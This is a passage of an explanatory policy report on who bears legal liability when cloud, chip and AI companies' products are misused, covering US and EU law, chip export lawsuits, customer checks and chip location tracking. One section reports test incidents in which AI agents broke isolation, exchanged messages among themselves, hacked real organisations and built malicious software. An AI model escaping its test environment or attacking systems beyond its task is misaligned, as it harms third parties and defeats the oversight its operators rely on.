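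The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 25 March 2026. It held that a provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways, by showing that the provider encouraged customers to infringe or that it sold a service tailored to infringement. Cox had not encouraged infringement, and its service was not tailored to it, since internet access has many lawful uses.

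*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) gives an example of liability for encouraging infringement. In 1911 the Supreme Court held a film company liable for making a short film of the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and advertising it to theatres. The theatres gave the unlawful performances, but the company had invited them to. A modern equivalent would be a cloud provider that advertises its servers as a good place to run pirated software.

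All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, but only seven joined Thomas's opinion. In Ochoa's reading, the majority seems to have abandoned a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, which held a firm liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Napster, a file-sharing service, lost in 2001 largely because it could identify infringing files and failed to act. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, thought the majority had gone further than necessary, according to Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*.

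The ruling weakens an incentive that the 1998 Act created. Congress gave internet providers a "safe harbour" from copyright claims if, among other things, they had a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Providers have less reason to meet that condition if they can keep serving known infringers without being liable. According to Sterne Kessler, the Court answered that the safe harbour protects providers but doesn't create liability for those outside it.

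### What does a warning change?

Suppose the police email the pensioner's cloud provider on Monday to say that the start-up is running a telephone fraud. The provider does nothing, and by Friday the start-up has defrauded ten more people. Unlike the Alassaf family, these victims can prove that the provider knew about a specific customer and a specific crime. But under the reasoning in Taamneh, they must also show that the provider consciously took part in the fraud. Continuing an ordinary rental may not be enough. If the provider had helped the start-up open a new account under a false name, the victims would have a much better claim.

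Cox doesn't directly apply to fraud, because it is a copyright decision. If the start-up were copying films instead, the film studios would now find it very hard to sue the provider for contributory infringement, even if they had sent it many notices. They might still claim vicarious liability, which applies when a firm can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. The appeals court rejected that claim against Cox, and the Supreme Court did not rule on it. A cloud provider that charges by the hour earns more when an infringer uses more chips, unlike one that charges a flat monthly fee, but it is uncertain whether that makes its profit direct enough.

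Lawyers already expect Cox to influence other fields. Ochoa predicts that defendants will rely on it in trademark cases, and Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* mentions generative AI services among those it might affect. In patent law, the Supreme Court had already held in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011) that carelessness about a patent does not make a firm liable for inducing others to infringe it. Ochoa explains that a firm is "willfully blind" only if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. On that test, a cloud provider might be liable if it closes its complaints inbox to avoid learning about a fraud, but might not be if it leaves the inbox unread because it has too few staff.

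Neither Taamneh nor Cox settles what care a reasonable cloud provider must take after a warning. State courts could still recognise a duty to investigate, which would probably help the ten later victims more than trying to prove that the provider was an accomplice.

### Section 230 and generated answers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If the start-up advertises its fraud on a rented web server, the provider can usually rely on Section 230 against a claim that it should have taken the page down, even after a warning. Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property, which is why Cox could not use it. The law is less relevant to rented processors, because the pensioner's complaint about a telephone call has little to do with publishing.

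The protection doesn't cover information that the service is responsible for creating "in whole or in part". If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, no one else seems to have provided that information. A developer could argue that the answer resembles a search result, because the user asked the question and the model learned its language from other people's writing. But a model composes new sentences rather than showing words that someone else wrote, as a search engine does.

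During the hearing in Gonzalez v. Google (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect generated content. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That Internet Companies Did Not “Aid and Abet” ISIS* (2023) notes that the Court then decided the case without ruling on Section 230's scope. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law as members of the House, have said it wasn't meant to cover generative AI. Their opinion doesn't bind courts, and the question remains open.

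In one early case, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could sue Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The judge also let the mother pursue Google as an alleged component supplier and accomplice, because of its role in developing the underlying technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The ruling suggests that a supplier further up the model chain can be sued if it helped build the product. A company that only rented out chips would be in a stronger position.

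### Europe's hosting exemption

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material it stores for a customer as long as it doesn't actually know about the material. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it, but the Act doesn't set a deadline in hours.

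A notice counts as knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A message that a specific web address shows a fake bank login page would probably be clear enough, but a message that some customer is training a dangerous model would not. The Act forbids governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything their customers store, so a host doesn't lose the exemption simply because it failed to look.

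A host that loses the exemption is not automatically liable. The victim must still prove a claim under national law, such as French or German rules on negligence. European law is still stricter than the Cox ruling towards a host that ignores specific notices. The company Cox might have escaped damages in Europe too, because the Act separately exempts firms that only transmit data, and receiving a notice doesn't end that exemption.

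The Act's introductory text lists cloud computing as an example of hosting. That category fits storing a customer's files, but it is harder to apply to running a calculation, which leaves nothing to take down. Model developers probably can't use the hosting exemption for their models' answers, because the customer provides only the question.

### Software as a product

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. A person injured by a defect doesn't have to prove carelessness, and can claim from the following firms:

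- the manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built in or allowed others to add;
- if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative;
- if there is no importer or representative in the EU, the fulfilment company that stores, packs and dispatches the product;
- as a last resort, a distributor that doesn't name one of these firms or its own supplier in time.

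A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer. If a German clinic's supplier retrains an American diagnostic model and the new version misses tumours, a patient can sue the supplier. Developers who publish free and open-source software outside a commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible for that product.

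Renting out processors is a service, so it is not normally covered. But an online service can count as a component if the product needs it to work. An example is a remote system that tells a delivery robot where to go.

The Directive deals with criminal misuse differently from most US courts. If a hacker exploits a security flaw to drive a robot into a pedestrian, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the pedestrian by blaming the hacker. The pedestrian must still show that the robot was defective. A language model that works as designed isn't defective merely because a criminal uses it, although a court may consider whether the manufacturer should have anticipated that use.

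Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use solely for work, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. The pensioner could not recover her $40,000 this way even if she lived in Lyon, and a company could not claim if an AI agent damaged its servers.

If someone harmed by a complex product makes a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

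### When a reseller takes on the provider's duties

Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must test and document it and manage its risks. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. Article 25 transfers these duties to a distributor, importer, operator of the AI system or other company that:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
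- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The first condition does not apply to a reseller that offers a general chatbot under its own brand, unless the chatbot is high-risk. But if a recruitment agency adapts the chatbot to rank job applicants, the agency becomes the provider. The original developer must then give the agency the necessary information and technical access, unless the developer had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

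These duties are not yet in force. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act relies on fines for enforcement and gives victims no right to damages. A breach could still help an injured person's claim, because the Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.

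A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped victims who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Victims of fraud and companies with damaged servers cannot use the Product Liability Directive, so they depend on rules that differ between EU countries.

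### Microchips in Russian missiles

Lawsuits in Texas have tested how far chip companies can be held liable for negligence when others misuse their chips. Five Ukrainian victims of Russian missile and drone attacks, or their representatives, sued the chipmakers Texas Instruments (TI), Intel and AMD, and the distributor Mouser Electronics. The complaint, as quoted by The Texas Lawbook, alleged that the companies had "extensive notice" from governments, investigators and the press that their products were reaching Russian and Iranian weapons. It blamed poor export controls and screening of distributors. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas Instruments accused of enabling Ukrainian bombing deaths*, the victims argued that the companies owed them a duty of reasonable care under Texas law.

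At a hearing on 19 May 2026, TI's lawyer, Tom Melsheimer, argued that the victims had not connected any company's chips to the attacks that hurt them. He cited the complaint's own statement that investigators had found chips from many manufacturers in the missiles and drones. On the standard of care, the victims' lawyer, Robert Julian, pointed to the export rules on knowing one's customers and investigating red flags. When Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked how a court would know what ordinary care was, Julian answered, "Expert testimony and common sense" (Curriden 2026, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*).

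Intel argued that federal export law displaced the claims. Judge Fitzwater disagreed in his ruling of 1 July, but he dismissed the case because the victims had not adequately alleged causation. They had to show that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in their injuries and that the harm wouldn't have happened without it (Curriden, 2026, *Judge: Ukrainian Plaintiffs Failed to Plead Causation*).

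The judge let the victims try again (Brewer (2026), *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*). They amended their claims, and in August the companies asked him to dismiss the amended claims too. At a hearing on 6 November, he seemed reluctant to accept that the companies had a duty to keep their parts out of Russian missiles, and asked where Texas law imposed one (Brewer (2026), *Judge Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes*). There were no reports of a decision by early December.

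The ruling on federal law could matter to sellers of AI chips, because it means complying with export controls might not protect them from a negligence suit. But it is one trial judge's view, and the victims lost anyway. Opioid distributors at least had a federal duty to look for suspicious orders, whereas the chipmakers' duty to the Ukrainians is in dispute.

Causation could be even harder to prove for rented AI chips. A chip found in missile wreckage may carry a manufacturer's mark, but nothing in a fraudulent phone call identifies the processor that generated the voice. The cloud provider's records might identify it, but a US plaintiff can usually demand those records only after the claim survives a motion to dismiss.

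A newer case concerns equipment that may be easier to identify. In August 2026, Ukrainian civilians and bereaved families sued Ubiquiti, a New York networking company, in Manhattan. They allege that its long-range wireless equipment was a key part of Russia's drone campaign, according to TechRadar's *Ubiquiti sued by Ukrainian families*. Littler's *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War* suggests more such lawsuits may follow.

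### When an AI company's own agents break in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using other software. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents were meant to work in isolation but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

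These incidents involved no criminal customer whose actions could break the chain of causation. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a court would look at the people and companies that built, tested and ran it. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

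The developer would be the most obvious defendant. A company that instructs an agent to break into computers in a test can foresee that the agent might attack real ones if the barriers fail. The federal computer-crime law would be less useful to the organisations because it generally requires intentional access. A developer might show that it believed the targets were simulated. A negligence claim avoids that problem, but the cost of investigating and repairing a system may count as purely financial loss.

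If an outside contractor had set up the test, responsibility would depend on who made which mistake. If the developer turned off the model's usual safeguards and the contractor forgot to block the internet connection, the contractor would have been careless, and the developer might have been too if it never checked the barriers. In US law, a company isn't normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work. The firms' contract can determine which of them ultimately pays, but it can't take away the victim's right to sue.

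The cloud provider whose machines ran the agents would have the best defence. Before the attack, it would have seen a well-known customer using its usual large number of processors. If the victim called the provider during the attack, and the provider could safely have stopped the attack, a court would have to decide whether it had a duty to do so.

### Should liability be wider?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that ordinary negligence law gives AI developers too little reason to prevent very large accidents. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability for training and deploying advanced models because he considers these activities abnormally dangerous. US courts already apply strict liability to blasting with explosives. The victim would not have to show which precaution the developer should have taken,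 which helps when nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe.

Weil also wants courts to award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. After a real catastrophe, the developer might be bankrupt or there might be no working courts. Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost is $100 million. If there is also a one in ten chance that the same danger will first produce a smaller accident for which a victim can sue, the court would add $1 billion to the damages in that case:

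$100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion

The developer would then face the expected cost of the catastrophe in advance. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance so that they could pay. The weakness is that a jury would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and small changes in its estimate would add or remove billions in damages.

Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, found in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) that developers already face considerable liability under existing law, especially if they neglect the industry's best safety practices. They also found that it is very uncertain how courts would apply that law. A developer that can't predict its liability may take too few precautions or hold back a useful product.

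Dean Ball, a policy analyst, would instead limit lawsuits over misuse. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), he proposes that private bodies, licensed by the government, set safety standards for AI developers. Developers who volunteered to follow the standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Specialists would write the standards in advance, instead of leaving juries in different states to work them out afterwards. But the pensioner would lose her claim against a certified developer, and the quality of the standards would depend on the private bodies that wrote them.

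Wider liability could also lead cloud providers to inspect private data or refuse small companies they don't know, if they had to pay for every customer's fraud. Developers that publish their model's weights cannot supervise its users, so strict liability for misuse might stop them from publishing.

Weil's argument seems most persuasive when the developer controls the dangerous activity, as when its own agent breaks out of a test. It is less persuasive for a cloud provider that cannot see what its customer is computing. A narrower duty to investigate specific, credible warnings would burden that provider much less. It would have come too late to help the pensioner, but it might have protected the ten people whom the start-up robbed after the police sent their email.

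## Can a provider find out who uses its computers, and for what?

A cloud provider can usually find out who pays for its computers, how many chips that customer uses and for how long. It is much harder to find out whom the customer works for and what the chips are calculating. The provider in the fraud example learned about the crime only because the police wrote to it. Many misuse rules punish only knowing supply, so a provider's liability depends heavily on which checks the law requires. As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no general requirement for cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, although BIS expects companies that sell advanced chips to foreign data centres to keep records of the checks those data centres run on their customers.

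### Proposals for identity checks

Banks have to identify their customers and watch for suspicious payments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. It opposes an outright ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, partly because US cloud companies would lose business. It argues that renting gives the US government more control than selling does. A provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses and cut it off at any time, whereas a buyer can combine chips from several small purchases into one large cluster.

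Under their scheme, a provider would focus on customers whose total computing operations exceeded a threshold. It would keep records, look for signs of fraud and report customers who matched the government's high-risk profiles. Officials would revise the threshold as training methods improved.

Egan and Heim chose total operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert one into the other. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million hours on chips with roughly the same peak speed as an H100, so a provider could have calculated:

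2.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 1,979 trillion operations per second ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

This is an upper limit, because chips in a large cluster rarely run at full speed. By the usual rule of thumb, V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of that limit. A provider that relied on its bills alone would therefore report some customers who were well below the threshold.

The following year, Heim and colleagues set out four roles for compute providers. As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models from theft. As a record keeper, it logs how much computing power each customer used, which helps investigators after an incident. As a verifier, it checks what customers say about themselves and their work, such as a developer's claim that its training run was too small to report. As an enforcer, it refuses or cuts off customers who break the rules. Airlines already do much of this when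 they keep passenger records, check identities and turn people away at the gate.

A provider that takes on these roles learns more about its customers, and that knowledge makes the provider easier to hold liable. Few providers are therefore likely to volunteer for all four.

US law has adopted only parts of these proposals. The November 2026 rule on rented chips uses a threshold, as Egan and Heim suggested, but it counts the chips available to restricted customers at one time instead of total operations. It also does not cover a customer who is developing something dangerous but has no ties to a restricted country. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's security requirements for model weights. The most direct attempt to make cloud providers keep records was a Commerce Department proposal of January 2024.

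### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The proposal covered US providers of infrastructure as a service and their foreign resellers. It carried out two executive orders. President Trump issued the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and disappearing before investigators could identify them. The second, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, added the training of large AI models.

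Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers. The provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and IP addresses, and then verify the customer's identity. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning the people who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it.

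A US provider could have kept selling through a foreign reseller only if the reseller also ran such a programme. The provider would have had to give Commerce a copy of the reseller's programme on request, and close the reseller's account within 30 days if there was evidence that the reseller was not following the programme. Commerce has little power over a small reseller in Dubai, but it can penalise the reseller's American supplier.

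The proposal would also have required a provider to report, within 15 days, any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. Executive Order 14110 set the initial threshold for such models at 10²⁶ operations. The provider would not have had to stop the training, but Commerce could have imposed "special measures" that forbade or restricted accounts for a particular foreign customer or for customers in a particular country.

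Industry groups objected that the definition of infrastructure as a service was broad enough to include small web hosts. Providers would also have had to ask every customer for information to find out which were foreign. Hackers could use stolen identities, and honest foreign customers who disliked the questions could move to a European or Chinese provider. The proposal offered an exemption to providers with a good programme for detecting and deterring abuse, which might have suited the largest cloud companies better than small ones.

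President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. His own 2021 order stayed in force, so Commerce could still finish the customer identification rules, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed a stricter version in August 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", defined as a set of machines, joined by a fast network, that could theoretically perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 50,500 H100 chips running eight-bit operations, more than 60 times as many as the November 2026 rule allows restricted customers to use.

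When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer planned to train such a model. The operator would have had to check again if the customer came back for another large job, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. Fines would have started at up to $50,000 and could have reached $10 million for related violations.

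Unlike the federal proposal, the bill treated foreign and American customers the same. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. The narrower law he signed a year later, SB 53, left out the duties on cluster operators.

### What the provider can see

Even without a legal duty, a provider can check several kinds of information.

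| What the provider can check | What it may reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership records | The customer's declared owners and parent | An owner who acts through someone else |
| Payments | Which account the money came from | Who supplied the money to that account |
| Number of chips and hours | The most computing power the job can have used | The purpose of the job |
| Power use | How busy the chips are, and when | Which model they are running |
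| Network traffic | How much data moves, when and between which addresses | The content, and users behind a relay |

Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data with each other. A finished model that serves the public gets more requests by day than by night, and it steadily receives questions and sends answers over the outside network. A provider cannot always tell the two apart, because some training methods also have the model generate huge numbers of answers and learn from the best ones. Heim and colleagues list evasion by customers as an unsolved problem.

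Encryption hides the content of traffic but not its volume or timing. A newer technique called confidential computing also encrypts data while the chip is working on it, so even the company running the servers can't read it. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, customers might use this technique to prove particular facts about a job, such as which data they trained on, without revealing anything else.

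Contracts can limit what a provider sees as much as encryption can. A customer may rent whole servers on terms that keep the provider's monitoring software off them, or lease only the space for its own machines. Regulators could require terms that allow monitoring, but customers with valuable models would want to know who could see the data.

None of these technical signals shows where a customer is headquartered. A Chinese company and a French one that train similar models will use similar amounts of electricity, so the provider still has to rely on ownership and payment records to tell them apart.

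### Why one check is not enough

Suppose a cloud provider checks a new customer in Singapore and finds that the company exists, its director has a valid passport, and its owners are Singaporean. The company could still be renting the chips for somebody else. An identity check shows who signed the contract, but the provider has to ask further questions to learn who will benefit from it. Those questions are warranted when a young company with no obvious product of its own orders millions of dollars of computing power.

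If a customer splits its work between several providers, none of them sees the total, so Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate. They also asked the government to publish guidance on antitrust law, since competitors that exchange information about their customers risk being accused of collusion.

Even an accurate check goes out of date if the customer gets a new parent company or starts reselling its capacity. Checking on a fixed schedule, such as once a year, could leave a change unnoticed for months. The provider would do better to check again after events such as a sudden increase in use, a payment from an unfamiliar company or a credible complaint.

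### The experience of banks

Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, and the results are not very encouraging. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily someone could set up an untraceable company. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Of the firms' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. The study tested these firms rather than banks, but a bank or cloud provider later has to check the kind of companies they create.

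Monitoring customers after they open an account produces many false alarms. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 of them. In one year they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the authorities 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. The institute wants lighter rules, however, and a report that nobody follows up at first may still help an investigation years later.

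The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That figure doesn't show how much crime the checks deterred, which is much harder to measure.

The checks can fail if a bank makes them only when a customer opens an account. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 after leaving 92% of its transaction volume out of its automatic monitoring for more than six years. Three money-laundering networks moved over $670 million through its accounts.

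The 19 banks in the survey spent about $2.4 billion a year on this work. Small banks spend more relative to their size. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks it studied, and less than 1% at the three largest. A small cloud company would probably face the same disadvantage against Amazon or Microsoft.

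Some customers lose access to banking altogether, because a bank may find it cheaper to close an account than to investigate it. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with their banks, such as delayed transfers or closed accounts. A cloud provider might similarly turn away a Malaysian start-up with a Chinese founder, even though the start-up could lawfully rent the chips.

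Cloud providers have one advantage over banks because very few customers rent thousands of advanced chips at a time, and each pays enough to justify a careful investigation. A scheme that covered only rentals of that size could therefore avoid much of the cost and exclusion seen in banking, but lowering the threshold would make the provider's work more like a bank's.

### How to locate a chip

Checks on customers don't show whether the chips are still in the data centre. Location verification tests this by contacting the chips. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, GPS isn't suitable because people can fake its signals and the real ones often don't get through a data centre's walls. Instead, a "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a message and times its reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, which proves which chip it is.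 Modern AI chips can already do this, according to Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after six milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

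300 × 6 ÷ 2 = 900 kilometres

The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so interfering with the timing only makes the chip look further away. The dummy servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme would have failed this test because their serial-number stickers couldn't sign a message.

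Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could defeat the timing check by having another machine in Singapore answer for the chip. A slow connection could also make a chip in Malaysia look as if it might be in China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that the method shows little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because they aren't connected. It suggests using timing as a first check and following up odd results with a video or on-site inspection. A video inspection is cheaper than a visit, but a dishonest data centre could stage it or fake the pictures with AI.

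IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that it would still deter large smuggling operations because they would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

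### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act changed very little before congressional leaders agreed to include it in the defence bill, according to Eastland. As of 4 December 2026, the most detailed recent version was the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June.

Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether a chip has gone illegally to China or another country of concern. It could take several forms:

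- regular inspections or stocktaking at the approved site;
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another reliable firm that it still has all the chips;
- timed messages to and from a landmark server;
- another method that Commerce considers good enough.

This is more flexible than the original 2025 Senate bill, which would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for every covered chip. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might now be able to sign a statement instead of installing tracking software.

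Commerce could also require companies to report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when someone has tampered with the mechanism. The company would have to report before anyone had proved diversion, as a drug distributor does with a suspicious order. A breach of the Act or its regulations would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so a company could be liable for failing to report even if the chip turned out to be in the right place.

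The June version also lets Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and "current end-user", and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, distributes or guards the chips. It doesn't define "end-user", which for a rented chip could mean the data centre, the customer with the contract or the company the customer works for. If Commerce chose the last, the record would be much more useful against remote access but much harder to keep accurate.

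### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for checking which chips they have and where those chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) describes the requirement more broadly, as covering AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out Nvidia's chips.

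Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software began as an optional tool. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) reported that customers would install it themselves to monitor their chips, and that it estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. In November, Nvidia reportedly made the software compulsory for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners. Even then, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If Nvidia does receive the data under the new requirement, it will be harder for the company to deny later that it knew where those chips were.

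The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small number compared with Nvidia's sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone by May 2026, although none had shipped by then.

### Finding the chip without finding the customer

In November, Jensen Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. Such a count would be a good answer to an accusation of smuggling, but it doesn't show who used the chips, since Megaspeed reportedly rented much of its equipment to Alibaba.

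The Chip Security Act has the same limit. The June version would have Commerce study ways to detect whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the mechanism it would then require only has to detect diversion to a country of concern. Remote access falls mainly to other measures. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which is part of the same defence package. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* treats the Remote Access Security Act as a separate response to the same problem.

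Nvidia has set a condition on who rents its chips, requiring cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* reports that sales staff communicated the condition verbally and that it applies only to future agreements. But a provider's share of revenue from China is a poor guide to what BIS now restricts. If a provider with 10,000 H100s earns 49% of its revenue from Chinese companies, and they pay the same prices as other customers, they may be using about 4,900 chips. The provider would meet Nvidia's condition, but that use would be more than six times BIS's threshold.

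### Privacy and commercial objections

The chip industry first objected that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster acknowledged that its representatives never put the claim in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that tracking can work, at least for checking which country a chip is in, but it doesn't show that the software can withstand a determined smuggler.

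A more serious concern is security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips. Critics have also compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for an encryption chip that officials could unlock. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia denies that there are any.

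The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the Act can't be used to require a kill switch for disabling chips remotely. The June version does rule that out, along with anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. This sensibly limits Commerce's powers, but it doesn't guarantee that every company will write secure software. Timing a signed reply at least reveals very little about the customer, because the landmark server doesn't need to see any customer data.

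Checking what the chips are doing would be far more intrusive. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI objected to a version of the act that raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". ITI warned that foreign customers who already distrust American technology would trust it even less if US officials could learn what they were running. The June version's list of mechanisms doesn't include such methods. Egan and Heim avoid much of this problem by relying on the amount of computing power a customer uses, which the provider already tracks for billing, but that amount alone can't identify a fraudster.

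Customers can also switch to other providers. One cloud company in Singapore told the Financial Times that it was struggling to find enough international customers to meet Nvidia's 51% condition. Heim and colleagues accept that customers may move to countries with weaker oversight unless governments agree on similar rules. Each condition Nvidia sets also gives buyers another reason to look for a different supplier.

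Foster wants to go further than tracking and plans to introduce a bill next year requiring advanced processors to have a licence to operate. Each chip would verify its licence before connecting. The government could then disable a smuggled chip as well as find it, but supporters could no longer reassure foreign buyers that American chips have no kill switch.

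## Would heavier liability deter unlawful transfers?

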